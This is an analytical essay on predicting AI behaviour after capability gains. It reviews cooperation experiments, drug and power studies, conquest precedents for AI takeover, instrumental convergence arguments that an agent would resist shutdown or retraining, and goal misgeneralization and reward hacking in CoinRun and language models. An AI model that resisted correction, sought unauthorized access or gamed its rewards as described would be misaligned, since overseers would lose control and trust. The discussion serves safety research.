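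A player who cooperates for gain should defect when there is only one round. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports a laboratory experiment in which more intelligent players did so more often. A 2009 study by Burks and colleagues, described by Proto and colleagues, points the other way. In that study, one person decided how much money to send to another, who then decided how much to send back. People with higher IQ scores sent more, although game theory predicts that a purely selfish player would send nothing. As responders, they sent back more than others did to people who had sent a lot, and less to people who had sent little.

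This matters for AI because people can currently switch off a model, retrain it or stop using it. A system that behaved well only for those reasons would be like a player who cooperates because many more rounds are expected. If a capability jump then let it avoid these consequences, its good record would be little evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

The economist Garett Jones had found a similar pattern in older data. *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) analysed 36 repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every 100 points on their university's average SAT score, the entrance test that many American colleges use. Jones had no scores for individual players, and selective universities differ in many ways besides their students' intelligence. Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel later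 measured players' reasoning directly and found that a pair's average score helped to predict whether both would cooperate. High scorers were also more likely to return a partner's cooperation in the second round. Jones attributes such results to patience and an understanding of the game, since players who think ahead pay more attention to the long-run reward.

All these players faced partners who could retaliate. Most also faced partners of roughly their own ability, whereas the worry about AI concerns partners of very unequal ability. When Proto and colleagues mixed high and low scorers in the same sessions, cooperation rose among both groups and the gap between their earnings narrowed over time, so the smarter players apparently did not profit at the others' expense. But these players did not know each other's scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*,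 Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues gave players information about each other's intelligence, and cooperation fell because high scorers trusted a partner less when they knew the partner had scored lower. In a second game, the two players preferred different ways of coordinating, though both would rather coordinate than not. When the difference in payoffs was small, high scorers who knew the scores tried to force the outcome they preferred, and coordination broke down.

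The gap between two students is tiny compared with the one people fear between humans and AI, and participants earned only about £20 each. Still, the experiments show that people with the same stated motives can behave differently depending on how long the game lasts or what they know about their partner, and a capability jump could change both.

### Drugs that raise ability

Experiments on enhancement avoid one weakness of these comparisons, because researchers can give a drug to some people and a placebo to others, or give both to the same person on different days. Two of the best-known candidate drugs are modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, and methylphenidate (sold under names such as Ritalin), which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

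In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) combined 47 studies of adults who were not sleep-deprived. They measured each effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between average scores on the drug and on placebo, divided by how widely scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The overall effect was 0.12 for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate, while d-amphetamine had no detectable effect. Methylphenidate's largest effects were on recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42).

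An effect of 0.21 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. On an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15, it would equal about three points, although the studies measured particular skills and not IQ. Benson-Tilsen assumes gains of 30 to 50 points when listing the effects of enhancement, roughly ten to sixteen times as much. The small figures could also be wrong, because 22 papers that might have qualified did not report the statistics that Roberts and colleagues needed.

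*Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, a small placebo-controlled trial in men, found no significant benefit from modafinil on any test, while caffeine improved sustained attention. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* criticizes part of the debate for focusing on drugs that would raise intelligence to superhuman levels, when the actual effects fall far short of what people expect.

These trials therefore can't show what a large gain in intelligence does to a person's character. They also measured memory and attention, usually within hours of a single dose, and did not test whether anyone became kinder or more selfish. Even if thousands of people have taken modafinil without becoming ruthless, that is almost no evidence about the effects of a much larger gain.

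### Drugs that change what people want

Some medicines have unintentionally had much larger effects on motivation. In Parkinson's disease, the brain loses cells that produce dopamine, a chemical used by the circuits for both movement and reward. Dopamine agonists mimic dopamine and help patients move, but some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

The largest survey is the 2010 DOMINION study, which was supported by a manufacturer. According to NEJM Journal Watch's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers randomly selected 3,090 patients during clinic visits in the United States and Canada and interviewed them about these four behaviours. About 17% of the patients on dopamine agonists had at least one of the disorders, compared with 7% of the other patients. Because the study surveyed patients at only one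 point in time, it can't show whether the disorder or the treatment came first.

*Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2017) dealt with this by interviewing 411 French patients every year, with an average follow-up of 3.3 years. According to NEJM Journal Watch, among patients who had no such disorder at the start, 52% of the 260 who ever took an agonist developed one, compared with 12% of the 46 who never took one of these drugs. Risk was higher with larger doses and longer treatment. The disorders remained common in patients who cut their dose, even by more than half, but those who stopped the drug no longer had significantly higher odds than patients who had never taken it.

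Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found a smaller difference among 470 patients in Luxembourg, 15.4% of those on agonists against 6.9% of the rest. They relied on a single item in a standard questionnaire, which may partly explain why their figures differ from the French ones. None of these studies assigned the drug at random, so patients on agonists may have differed from the rest in other ways. The group of French patients who had never taken an agonist was also small.

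Even so, this is some of the best evidence that an intervention aimed at one function can change what a person pursues. The change often took years to appear, so a check after the first month would have missed many cases. Roughly half of the French patients who took the drugs did not develop it. Because the drugs made nobody more intelligent, the result supports the possibility of value drift as a side effect but is not evidence about whether intelligence itself causes it. Researchers can separately test, directly on AI models, whether training a model for one skill changes its other tendencies.

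### More ability without better morals

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, both philosophers, thought that cognitive enhancement could be dangerous even if it left everyone's values exactly as they were. Their argument in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008) runs roughly as follows:

1. Enhancing people's cognition would speed up science.
2. Faster science would put weapons capable of mass killing within reach of more people.
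3. Causing great harm is easier than doing an equal amount of good.
4. A small minority would be willing to use such weapons, and one success could be enough for a catastrophe.
5. So enhancing cognition without also improving people's moral character may make the world worse.

Suppose that one person in 100,000 would kill millions if able to, and that one in a million is able to. If ability and willingness are unrelated, the expected number of people who are both able and willing in a population of 8 billion is 0.08. If ability spreads to one person in 10,000, the expected number rises to 8, even if no one becomes more willing to kill. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how greater ability can increase the danger from a few extreme people while the average person behaves as before.

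Elizabeth Fenton replied in *The Perils of Failing to Enhance* (2010) that Persson and Savulescu exaggerate the risks of cognitive enhancement and undervalue its benefits. Improving people's moral character biologically would require a great deal of new science, which cognitive enhancement could provide sooner. Slowing enhancement would therefore delay the remedy they recommend, and perhaps also solutions to existing dangers. The philosopher John Harris argued that better reasoning is often itself a moral improvement, because prejudices such as racism rest partly on false beliefs.

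Harris's point applies to people whose bad behaviour comes from mistakes, but hardly to a clever person who understands the harm and wants it anyway. Fenton's holds only if smarter scientists develop defences before the weapons become cheap. Persson and Savulescu think destruction has the advantage, while Benson-Tilsen thinks good outcomes need more ideas and so gain more from extra intelligence. There are no enhanced people to study, so no experiment on them bears on this disagreement.

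The argument also depends on people having different dispositions. If a company runs a million copies of one AI model, they may all have much the same dispositions, so there might be no malicious minority, or no decent majority to restrain malicious copies. The argument applies more easily to humans who use AI, since a capable model available to everyone is also available to the few who would misuse it.

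### Power and character

People can gain power without becoming smarter, so studies of power address more directly what people do with new options. A familiar view is that power corrupts people, and another is that it lets them act on the character they already had.

DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, tested the two ideas with a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. They measured each person's "moral identity", roughly how central being moral is to that person's self-image. People with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while those with a strong one acted less selfishly. The researchers traced the difference to moral awareness, because feeling powerful made the first group less likely to notice that a situation raised a moral issue and the second group more likely to.

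If this is right, an observer could partly predict how people will behave after they gain power by measuring a trait beforehand. That would help anyone who wants to test AI systems in advance. But people with a weak moral identity might behave like people with a strong one while they have little power, so the observer has to measure the right trait and can't rely on past conduct alone.

Experimenters often create a feeling of power by asking people to recall a time when they had it, but other laboratories have not always replicated the effects. Lammers et al. suggest that the method works only when such memories come easily. They found this for confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour, and argue that some replications may have failed because participants found it harder to think of an example. This is plausible, but the researchers proposing it work on these effects themselves, and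 it makes failed replications easier to dismiss. If the effect of a few minutes of remembering depends on how easily the memory comes, it is a weak guide to what happens to a person who takes over a country.

The power people receive in laboratory studies is also small and temporary. A participant may control how some money is divided, but she leaves an hour later and the experimenter can see what she did. Real rulers gain more power, but people who reach high office are rarely typical, and many of them fought for it. Power may have made a dictator cruel, or he may have been cruel before he took it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give great power to people chosen at random, which they would not be allowed to do.

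### Small groups that conquered large ones

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, discusses three historical cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Between 1507 and 1515, Afonso de Albuquerque used small Portuguese fleets to seize several of the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade.

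Kokotajlo argues that an AI might take over without being vastly more capable than everyone else, because the invaders won quickly with only a modest advantage. They had better weapons and ships and more experience of conquest, but they came before the industrial revolution and had only a tiny share of the world's resources. They also knew little about the places they attacked and often fought among themselves.

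The main objection is that the Spanish had a lot of help. Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs fought alongside Cortés, and smallpox killed many of the defenders, including an emperor, before the final siege. Pizarro arrived as the Inca were finishing a civil war. After critics emphasised disease, Kokotajlo added the caveat that such conquests may be possible mainly in times of chaos.

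The help from allies doesn't clearly weaken his argument, since the Spanish won partly by recruiting one side of a local quarrel, and an AI could do the same with rival companies or states. Disease is harder to dismiss, because the invaders did not plan it and the outcome might have been different without it. Afonso is the most useful example here because no epidemic helped him. But he took ports and fortresses rather than an empire, and he failed to take Aden in 1513.

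All three men are also on the list because they succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland through Florida in 1528, and only four of his expedition are known to have returned. Estimating the probability that a small, better-armed group takes over would require counting every such attempt, as Barnett recommends for any argument from past cases.

These conquests provide little evidence that gaining an advantage changes what people want. The Spanish had set out looking for gold and land, and their advantage let them take both. An AI with no interest in ruling anyone would not develop that interest merely because conquest had become easy. The cases are evidence about capability, so an argument that AI will try to take over needs other grounds for thinking it would be inclined to try.

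### Humans and other apes

Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, but they differ far more in ability than the Spanish and the Aztecs did. There are more than 8 billion people and perhaps a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and suggests that humanity's fate could come to depend on a superintelligent AI in the same way.

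People have mostly harmed apes without hating them, by clearing forests for farmland and timber and by hunting apes for meat. Soares expects the same kind of harm from an AI with no concern for people.

Humans also protect apes. The number of mountain gorillas rose from about 250 in the early 1980s to more than 1,000 by 2018, largely because of rangers, vets and tourism. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health announced that it would stop supporting invasive research on chimpanzees. The apes could not have forced either change, so some humans evidently care about weaker creatures for reasons unrelated to retaliation.

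But protection came after most of the damage, and it is easiest where few people want the land. It also reflects human feelings about animals that resemble us, and an AI might have no equivalent feelings. Even the protected gorillas live where people allow them to. Humans have endangered their closest relatives even though many people wish them well, so mild goodwill towards humans might not be enough to keep us safe from a much more capable AI.

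A further difference, in the other direction, is that developers have a say in how AI turns out, whereas chimpanzees had none in how humans did. The comparison with apes shows how much a weaker group could lose if developers' efforts fail, but not how likely they are to fail.

### Beyond the human range

Almost all the measurements in this section come from people within the ordinary range of human ability. Jones's data cover universities with different average SAT scores. His straight line, if extended far enough, would predict that players cooperate in more than 100% of rounds, so the relation must bend somewhere. Experiments on students can't show where it bends, or whether cooperation falls once a player no longer needs a partner. Researchers face the same difficulty when they predict the behaviour of larger AI models from that of smaller ones.

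A pattern found by comparing people also may not hold when one person changes. Skilled typists tend to be both faster and more accurate than beginners, but when one typist speeds up, she makes more mistakes. Similarly, students with high reasoning scores may cooperate more partly because of their schooling, their patience or the people they grew up with. Raising someone's score with a drug or an implant would not change those things. In the same way, a developer can make an AI model more capable without supplying the other things that may shape intelligent people's habits, so the model may not acquire those habits.

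Drug trials compare the same person, or similar people, with and without a treatment. But the drugs that improved cognition did so only very slightly, and the Parkinson's drugs changed what people wanted without making them smarter. The gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees is large enough for the analogy, but no individual ape ever became human, so we can't learn from it whether a mind that crossed such a gap would keep its earlier values.

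## Predicting a smarter agent from its goals

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a person with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write one. Vinge came to think that writers face this problem whenever they imagine minds greater than their own. People who study AI face it too, since experiments on students and patients have only tested minds well within the human range. One way around the problem is to ask what a smarter agent wants and predict that it will probably get it, without trying to predict how it thinks.

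### Vinge's principle

If you knew every move the chess computer Deep Blue would make, you could play at least as well as it does by copying them. So if it plays better than you do, you can't know all its moves in advance. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits this claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could not play it any better.

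A reader of the Arbital article objected that someone could predict each of Deep Blue's moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. That is true in principle, though it would take far too long. AI developers can similarly run a copy of a model in a test and watch what it does. But they can do this only once the model exists, and only in situations they can set up, so it doesn't help them predict behavior before a capability jump. An AI system that designs its own successor likewise has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

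### Knowing the result but not the moves

Suppose a novice plays a strong chess engine. In a typical position she sees five plausible moves for the engine and can't tell which it will play, so she gives each a 20% chance. She also gives the engine a 99.9% chance of winning. This is called Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure what a smarter agent will do but fairly sure what its actions will achieve. Against an even stronger engine, she might guess fewer moves correctly and be more confident of losing.

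If she instead played an opponent who picks one of her five candidate moves at random, her forecast of the next move would be the same, but she would no longer expect to lose. Even if the engine's choice is always among her five, the random opponent has only about a 1 in 10²⁸ chance of matching it for 40 moves in a row. She should look for a trap if the engine gives up its queen, whereas the same move by the random opponent is probably a blunder.

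Her confidence depends on knowing that the engine is trying to win. Suppose it would win 99.9% of the time if it were trying to win and only 0.1% of the time if someone had set it to lose, and there is a 10% chance that someone has. Her estimate of its chance of winning is then 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 90%. A stronger engine would barely change this figure, because nearly all her remaining doubt is about its goal.

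### A stronger claim of unpredictability

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. She could then make the same decisions herself, so she would be as smart as it is.
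3. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
4. This is a contradiction, so she can't predict its decisions.

The argument shows at most that nobody can predict all of the system's decisions. People may still predict many of them, just as a novice can predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and that we can often predict an outcome without knowing the steps to it. He compares this to predicting a common physical process without tracking each atom.

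He suggests, as a rough rule, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. If so, a capability jump would make individual actions much harder to predict. A system that isn't smarter than people can also surprise them if it searches through options they find hard to handle.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, but this doesn't follow from the proof. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they could make sure it only made legal ones. Chess has a complete list of legal moves, and nobody has such a list for an AI that acts in the wider world. Complete safety may still be impossible for that kind of AI, but the reason would be that people can't specify and enforce the right limits. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can decide, for every possible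 program, whether it will ever produce a particular output. The theorem doesn't rule out proving something about one program, especially one designed to be easy to check.

### Adding up over possible goals

For most AI models, nobody knows the goal as surely as a chess programmer does. The novice's calculation extends to any number of possible goals:

P(behaviour) = sum over goals of P(goal) × P(behaviour given goal)

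Suppose we want the probability that a new model will seek unauthorized access to other computers. It may have the goal its developers intended, a proxy that merely went along with the intended goal in training (such as getting high ratings), or some other goal. With invented numbers:

| Goal | P(goal) | P(seeks access given goal) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Proxy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.060 |
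| Other | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.117 |

The total risk is 11.7%, and about 94% of it comes from the two less likely goals. Assuming that the model had its most likely goal would have given an estimate of 1%. Halving the risk under the intended goal would lower the total only to about 11.4%, while moving 0.1 of the probability from the proxy to the intended goal would lower it to 8.8%.

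A capability jump could change the result even if every goal remained as likely as before. If a more capable model could break into computers that it couldn't break into before, the conditional probabilities for the proxy and the other goal might rise to 0.6 and 0.9, which would make the total 21.7%.

People have to infer the probabilities of the goals largely from conduct, which is itself difficult. The row for other goals is also hard to fill in, because it requires a probability of seeking access for goals that nobody has listed. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a reason to include that row, and his instrumental convergence thesis is a reason to make that probability high.

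### Whether intelligence limits goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so neither determines the other.

Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that a very intelligent agent would discover what is truly worth doing and then do it. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire, so an agent might learn every moral truth and remain unmoved. Even if Hume was wrong, a strong enough existing desire could outweigh the agent's new moral beliefs. An agent might also be excellent at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp moral truths.

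Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. His preference may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at getting what he prefers, and that skill is roughly what Bostrom means by intelligence.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls it unrealistic to separate intelligence from values. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence already contains values. On this view, a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips is highly implausible.

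This argument is about how minds develop, while Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, so both could be right. If AI systems also acquire values along with their abilities, some goals are much more likely than others, and we shouldn't assume that an AI is as likely to want to make paperclips as to help users. But those values could still be bad for people, just as a mosquito's senses serve its own needs and not ours.

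### Aims that serve many goals

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five such aims: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

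He expects the method to work better on more intelligent agents. If he is right, that is a rare advantage, since most evidence about AI becomes less reliable after a large capability gain. But the method predicts only an agent's aims, and a superintelligence might pursue them through plans that no human would think of.

An agent whose only goal is to keep a lake clean for the next fifty years would not value its own existence. But it would have a reason to avoid being shut down, because if it is still running in ten years, it can deal with whatever pollutes the lake then. This argument requires that the goal extend into the future and that the agent be more useful than whatever would replace it. If a better lake-cleaning system were ready to take over, the agent could serve its goal by letting people switch it off.

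The agent also has a reason to resist retraining. If developers retrained it to wash windows, it would survive but would stop looking after the lake. Bostrom considers preserving goals more fundamental than survival for software agents, because a program can copy itself or move to another computer, and any copy with the same goal can pursue it. The argument applies only to final goals. A sensible agent often changes its intermediate aims, for example by switching from banning boats to installing filters after it learns that a ban doesn't work.

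A large capability gain may weaken some of Bostrom's exceptions to goal preservation more than others. A very powerful agent would have less need of deals, so it would gain less from adopting promise-keeping as a final goal, though if it had adopted that goal earlier, it would have a reason to keep it. Dropping a rarely relevant goal would save little if storage became plentiful. But more intelligence would not remove an agent's wish to satisfy or frustrate other people's preferences about its goals, or its wish to become an agent motivated by compassion.

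Developers who want a model to accept retraining hope it will let them change its goals because they want to. People sometimes deliberately change their own goals too. For example, someone may decide to have a child, expecting to value the child in a way she doesn't yet.

Cognitive enhancement doesn't always help an agent reach its goals. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need to be intelligent itself, and intelligence uses resources. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom thinks enhancement would be most valuable to an agent with nearly unlimited goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence.

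He argues that even a modest goal can lead to an unlimited demand for resources. An agent that wants to make 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had made 32, since each check would make it slightly more certain. It would go on doing this if it gave up nothing by using the resources and no other action served its goal better.

Bostrom also warns against relying on good behaviour that merely serves another goal. Suppose an agent wants only to calculate digits of pi, and cooperates with people because they maintain its computers. If it later expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, it would immediately stop cooperating. Its goal would not have changed, just as a selfish player's goal doesn't change when she defects in a repeated game after learning that the current round is the last.

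### Desires drawn at random

Bostrom doesn't specify how to measure "a wide range" of goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes the claim precise by imagining a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are completely unknown. He represents its desires by giving each possible world, meaning each complete way history could go, a score for how well it satisfies Sia. He draws the scores at random under three conditions:

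1. Every world has the same expected score.
2. Scores are equally likely to fall above or below that expected score by any given amount.
3. The score of one world reveals nothing about the score of another.

Sia chooses the act with the highest expected score.

For any two acts, such as seizing a power station and leaving it alone, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. With four acts to choose from, it has at least a one-in-eight chance of choosing any particular one. Gallow therefore finds no general tendency towards self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources, though he does find three weaker tendencies.

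One is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act's expected score is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and averages of many random scores tend to be close to the middle. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for every world:

spread of an act's expected score = spread of one world's score × √(sum of the squared probabilities)

Across possible goals, the scores of an act with a certain outcome have twice the spread of those of an act with four equally likely outcomes, so the certain act is more likely to score highest, and also lowest. In one of Gallow's examples, three acts have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen. He doubts that this effect favours the aims on Bostrom's list. Cognitive enhancement may even leave more to chance, because Sia can't know what it will choose afterwards.

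Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the first prize. Keeping them lets it pick the better of two outcomes, while changing them leads to only one. If the scores it gives these three outcomes come from the same distribution, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

Sia's remaining tendency is to choose acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees one prize a day for ten days, and the game ends when it takes a prize. The first prize has a one-in-ten chance of being the best, so Sia will wait nine times out of ten. Gallow points out that this tendency differs from self-preservation. If a safe option ended the game, but surviving a round of Russian roulette gave Sia another choice, Sia could be more likely to play roulette.

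Gallow adds that a choice can be more likely than any of the alternatives and still be unlikely. If you ask people for a number up to a billion, they are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to pick 500,000,000.

Gallow also questions the inference that an agent is likely to pursue whatever would be useful to it. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he values his time more, so he doesn't try to become a billionaire. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire such things with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about its desires. He seems to take this too far, since a more capable agent usually needs less time and runs less risk of failure, which helps it satisfy many different desires.

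The philosopher David Thorstad also separates the two claims in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the leading defences of the thesis, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, don't establish a version of it strong enough to support the usual argument that AI will try to disempower humanity.

### Whether Gallow's model leaves out the point

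A reader of Gallow's draft objected that his models contain no actions like those on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring technology, whose purpose is to put an agent in a better position later. The reader proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers, which an agent can edit over a million steps. In this world, an early action improves the agent's technology and makes its later edits more powerful.

Random desires may favour a complete plan that includes the improvement as often as one that doesn't, as Gallow proved. But nearly all the best plans could still begin with the improvement. Similarly, any two lottery tickets are equally likely to win, but a shop that sold 90% of the tickets probably sold the winner. To predict whether an AI will seek power, we need to know its likely first step, which we can't learn by comparing two particular plans.

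Gallow replied that his results apply to every decision, including ones with many stages. He also saw two opposing tendencies in the reader's example. An agent is more likely to gain power early if doing so opens up more plans, but less likely if those plans leave more to chance. He didn't know which would be stronger.

The reader suggested making the world fully predictable and keeping the number of available actions constant, so that neither tendency applies. Whether one first step has an advantage then depends on what Sia cares about. If Sia gives every complete history an unrelated random score, and each first step leads to equally many histories, neither step has an advantage. If Sia cares mainly about the final outcome, and values similar outcomes similarly, being able to reach a wider range of outcomes will help satisfy most desires. Developers usually train AI systems on tasks with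 a desired outcome, so the reader's assumptions seem closer to the systems people want to predict.

Other critics objected to drawing goals at random at all, because training produces some goals more often than others and those frequencies are what matter. Gallow answered that drawing desires at random was the most natural interpretation of the thesis he could find, and he asked what distribution his critics would use instead. That is a fair reply to someone who claims to know nothing about an AI's goals. But neither Gallow's theorem nor Bostrom's thesis gives the numbers in the table for a real model.

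Yampolskiy claims that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals. This is a stronger claim than Bostrom's, and one of Gallow's simpler examples refutes it. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would deliver it later if it first stopped to accumulate resources.

### When usefulness gives an agent a reason

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. The natural answer is that the action makes success more likely, but this definition needs a baseline for comparison.

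We can't define promoting a goal as giving the agent a better chance of success than doing nothing would. Suppose a job applicant will get the job unless she does anything further. Doing nothing promotes her goal, but it can't meet this definition because it can't give her a better chance than itself. Comparing the action with the agent's earlier chance of success also fails. Suppose a lecturer has a 91% chance of tenure because she will probably publish regularly. Publishing occasionally would give her a 75% chance, so on this definition it would work against her goal, even though she would have almost no chance if she never published.

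Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only compared with a specific alternative. He gives the example of a man named Brett, who is more likely to get almost anything he wants if he eats people than if he eats poison. Other people needn't worry about this unless Brett is likely to face a choice between only those two options.

Sharadin thinks Bostrom's argument has the same problem. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with extreme resources than with none, but an AI will rarely have to choose between the two. It would be more alarming if almost any goal were easier to achieve with extreme resources than with moderate ones, but this is false for many goals. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin argues that the alarming conclusion doesn't follow even if promoting a goal means making the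 world match it more closely.

Bostrom's paperclip example is a partial answer. Extra resources might raise the agent's confidence that it had made 32 paperclips from 99.99% to 99.999%, so they would promote its goal more than moderate resources would. Sharadin thinks that such reasons to acquire extra resources, if they exist, are probably very weak. But even a weak reason can determine what an agent does if the agent has no reason to do anything else. An agent that pursues one goal relentlessly is therefore much more dangerous than one that also cares about time, rules or other tasks.

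### Systems that pursue goals loosely

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that capable AI systems must be this relentless. A utility maximizer always takes the action that best serves a fixed ranking of outcomes. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a system that pushes towards a goal without doing this. No physical system could do all the calculations that utility maximization requires, so she concludes that every real agent is a pseudo-agent to some degree.

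A thermostat is at one end of her spectrum, and a system that also controls the windows is further along. A system near the other end would buy research, influence the surrounding culture and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. A household robot could tidy reliably by following a huge number of rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. Such a robot would have no reason to look for strange new ways to make the house tidy, or to make itself pursue tidiness more consistently.

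Some people expect economic pressure to favour maximizers, because a customer can give one an objective and leave it to work out the rest. Grace replies that customers who couldn't state their objective perfectly would also suffer from the side effects. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to favour some goal-directedness, probably more than is good for society, but not the most extreme kind.

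Another argument is that inconsistent agents will notice their inconsistencies and fix them. Grace gives the example of an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. It now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. She suspects that most repairs work better than this, but she thinks the strength and speed of the pressure towards consistency are empirical questions.

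Parts of her picture are out of date. In one of her scenarios, most demand is for systems that turn an input, such as a text prompt, into an output without trying to change the world. Companies now use AI agents for long tasks, so there is a market for systems that pursue results. Her distinction still matters, because an agent can work towards a result for hours without seizing every opportunity that would help.

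If Grace is right, the table of goals needs another row for systems with no single stable goal. Suppose that row has a probability of 0.5 and such systems have a 2% chance of seeking unauthorized access. If the original three rows share the other half in the same proportions, the total chance falls from 11.7% to about 6.9%. It would rise again if greater capability made systems pursue their goals more consistently. Researchers have begun to measure whether this happens in existing models.

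## What past behaviour can prove about new situations

A model's goals are hard to infer from its behaviour because many goals can produce the same behaviour. A courier who always takes the same road to the depot may like that road, or it may be the only one she knows. Her delivery record is identical in both cases until somebody closes the road. Philosophers call it underdetermination when more than one hypothesis fits all the evidence. More evidence of the same kind doesn't help to choose between the hypotheses.

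### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example in AI comes from the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it, giving 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward. The levels varied a great deal, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

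An agent trained on video game levels that always had a coin at the end learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. They consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because an agent that keeps its skills can use them to cause much worse results.

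A success rate alone can hide the problem. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid lava and monsters.

"Go right" was also only one possible description of what the agent had learned, since it might have been heading for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, and it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Another part of the system, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. The two parts had apparently learned different goals, neither of which was the coin.

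In another of their experiments, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. This is hard to call a mistake, because a person with the same training wouldn't know whether the colour or the shape mattered.

### Language models that learn where the answer is

Researchers have since produced similar failures in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on a set in which the correct answer was always option A. They rewarded only correct answers. When they shuffled the options, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.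 Some larger Qwen2.5 models remained accurate after the same training.

Several models could still do the mathematics, but they chose A even after working out the right answer in their written reasoning. One model did this on 66% of the test questions according to another AI model that judged its reasoning, though on only 19% according to a simpler check for the correct number.

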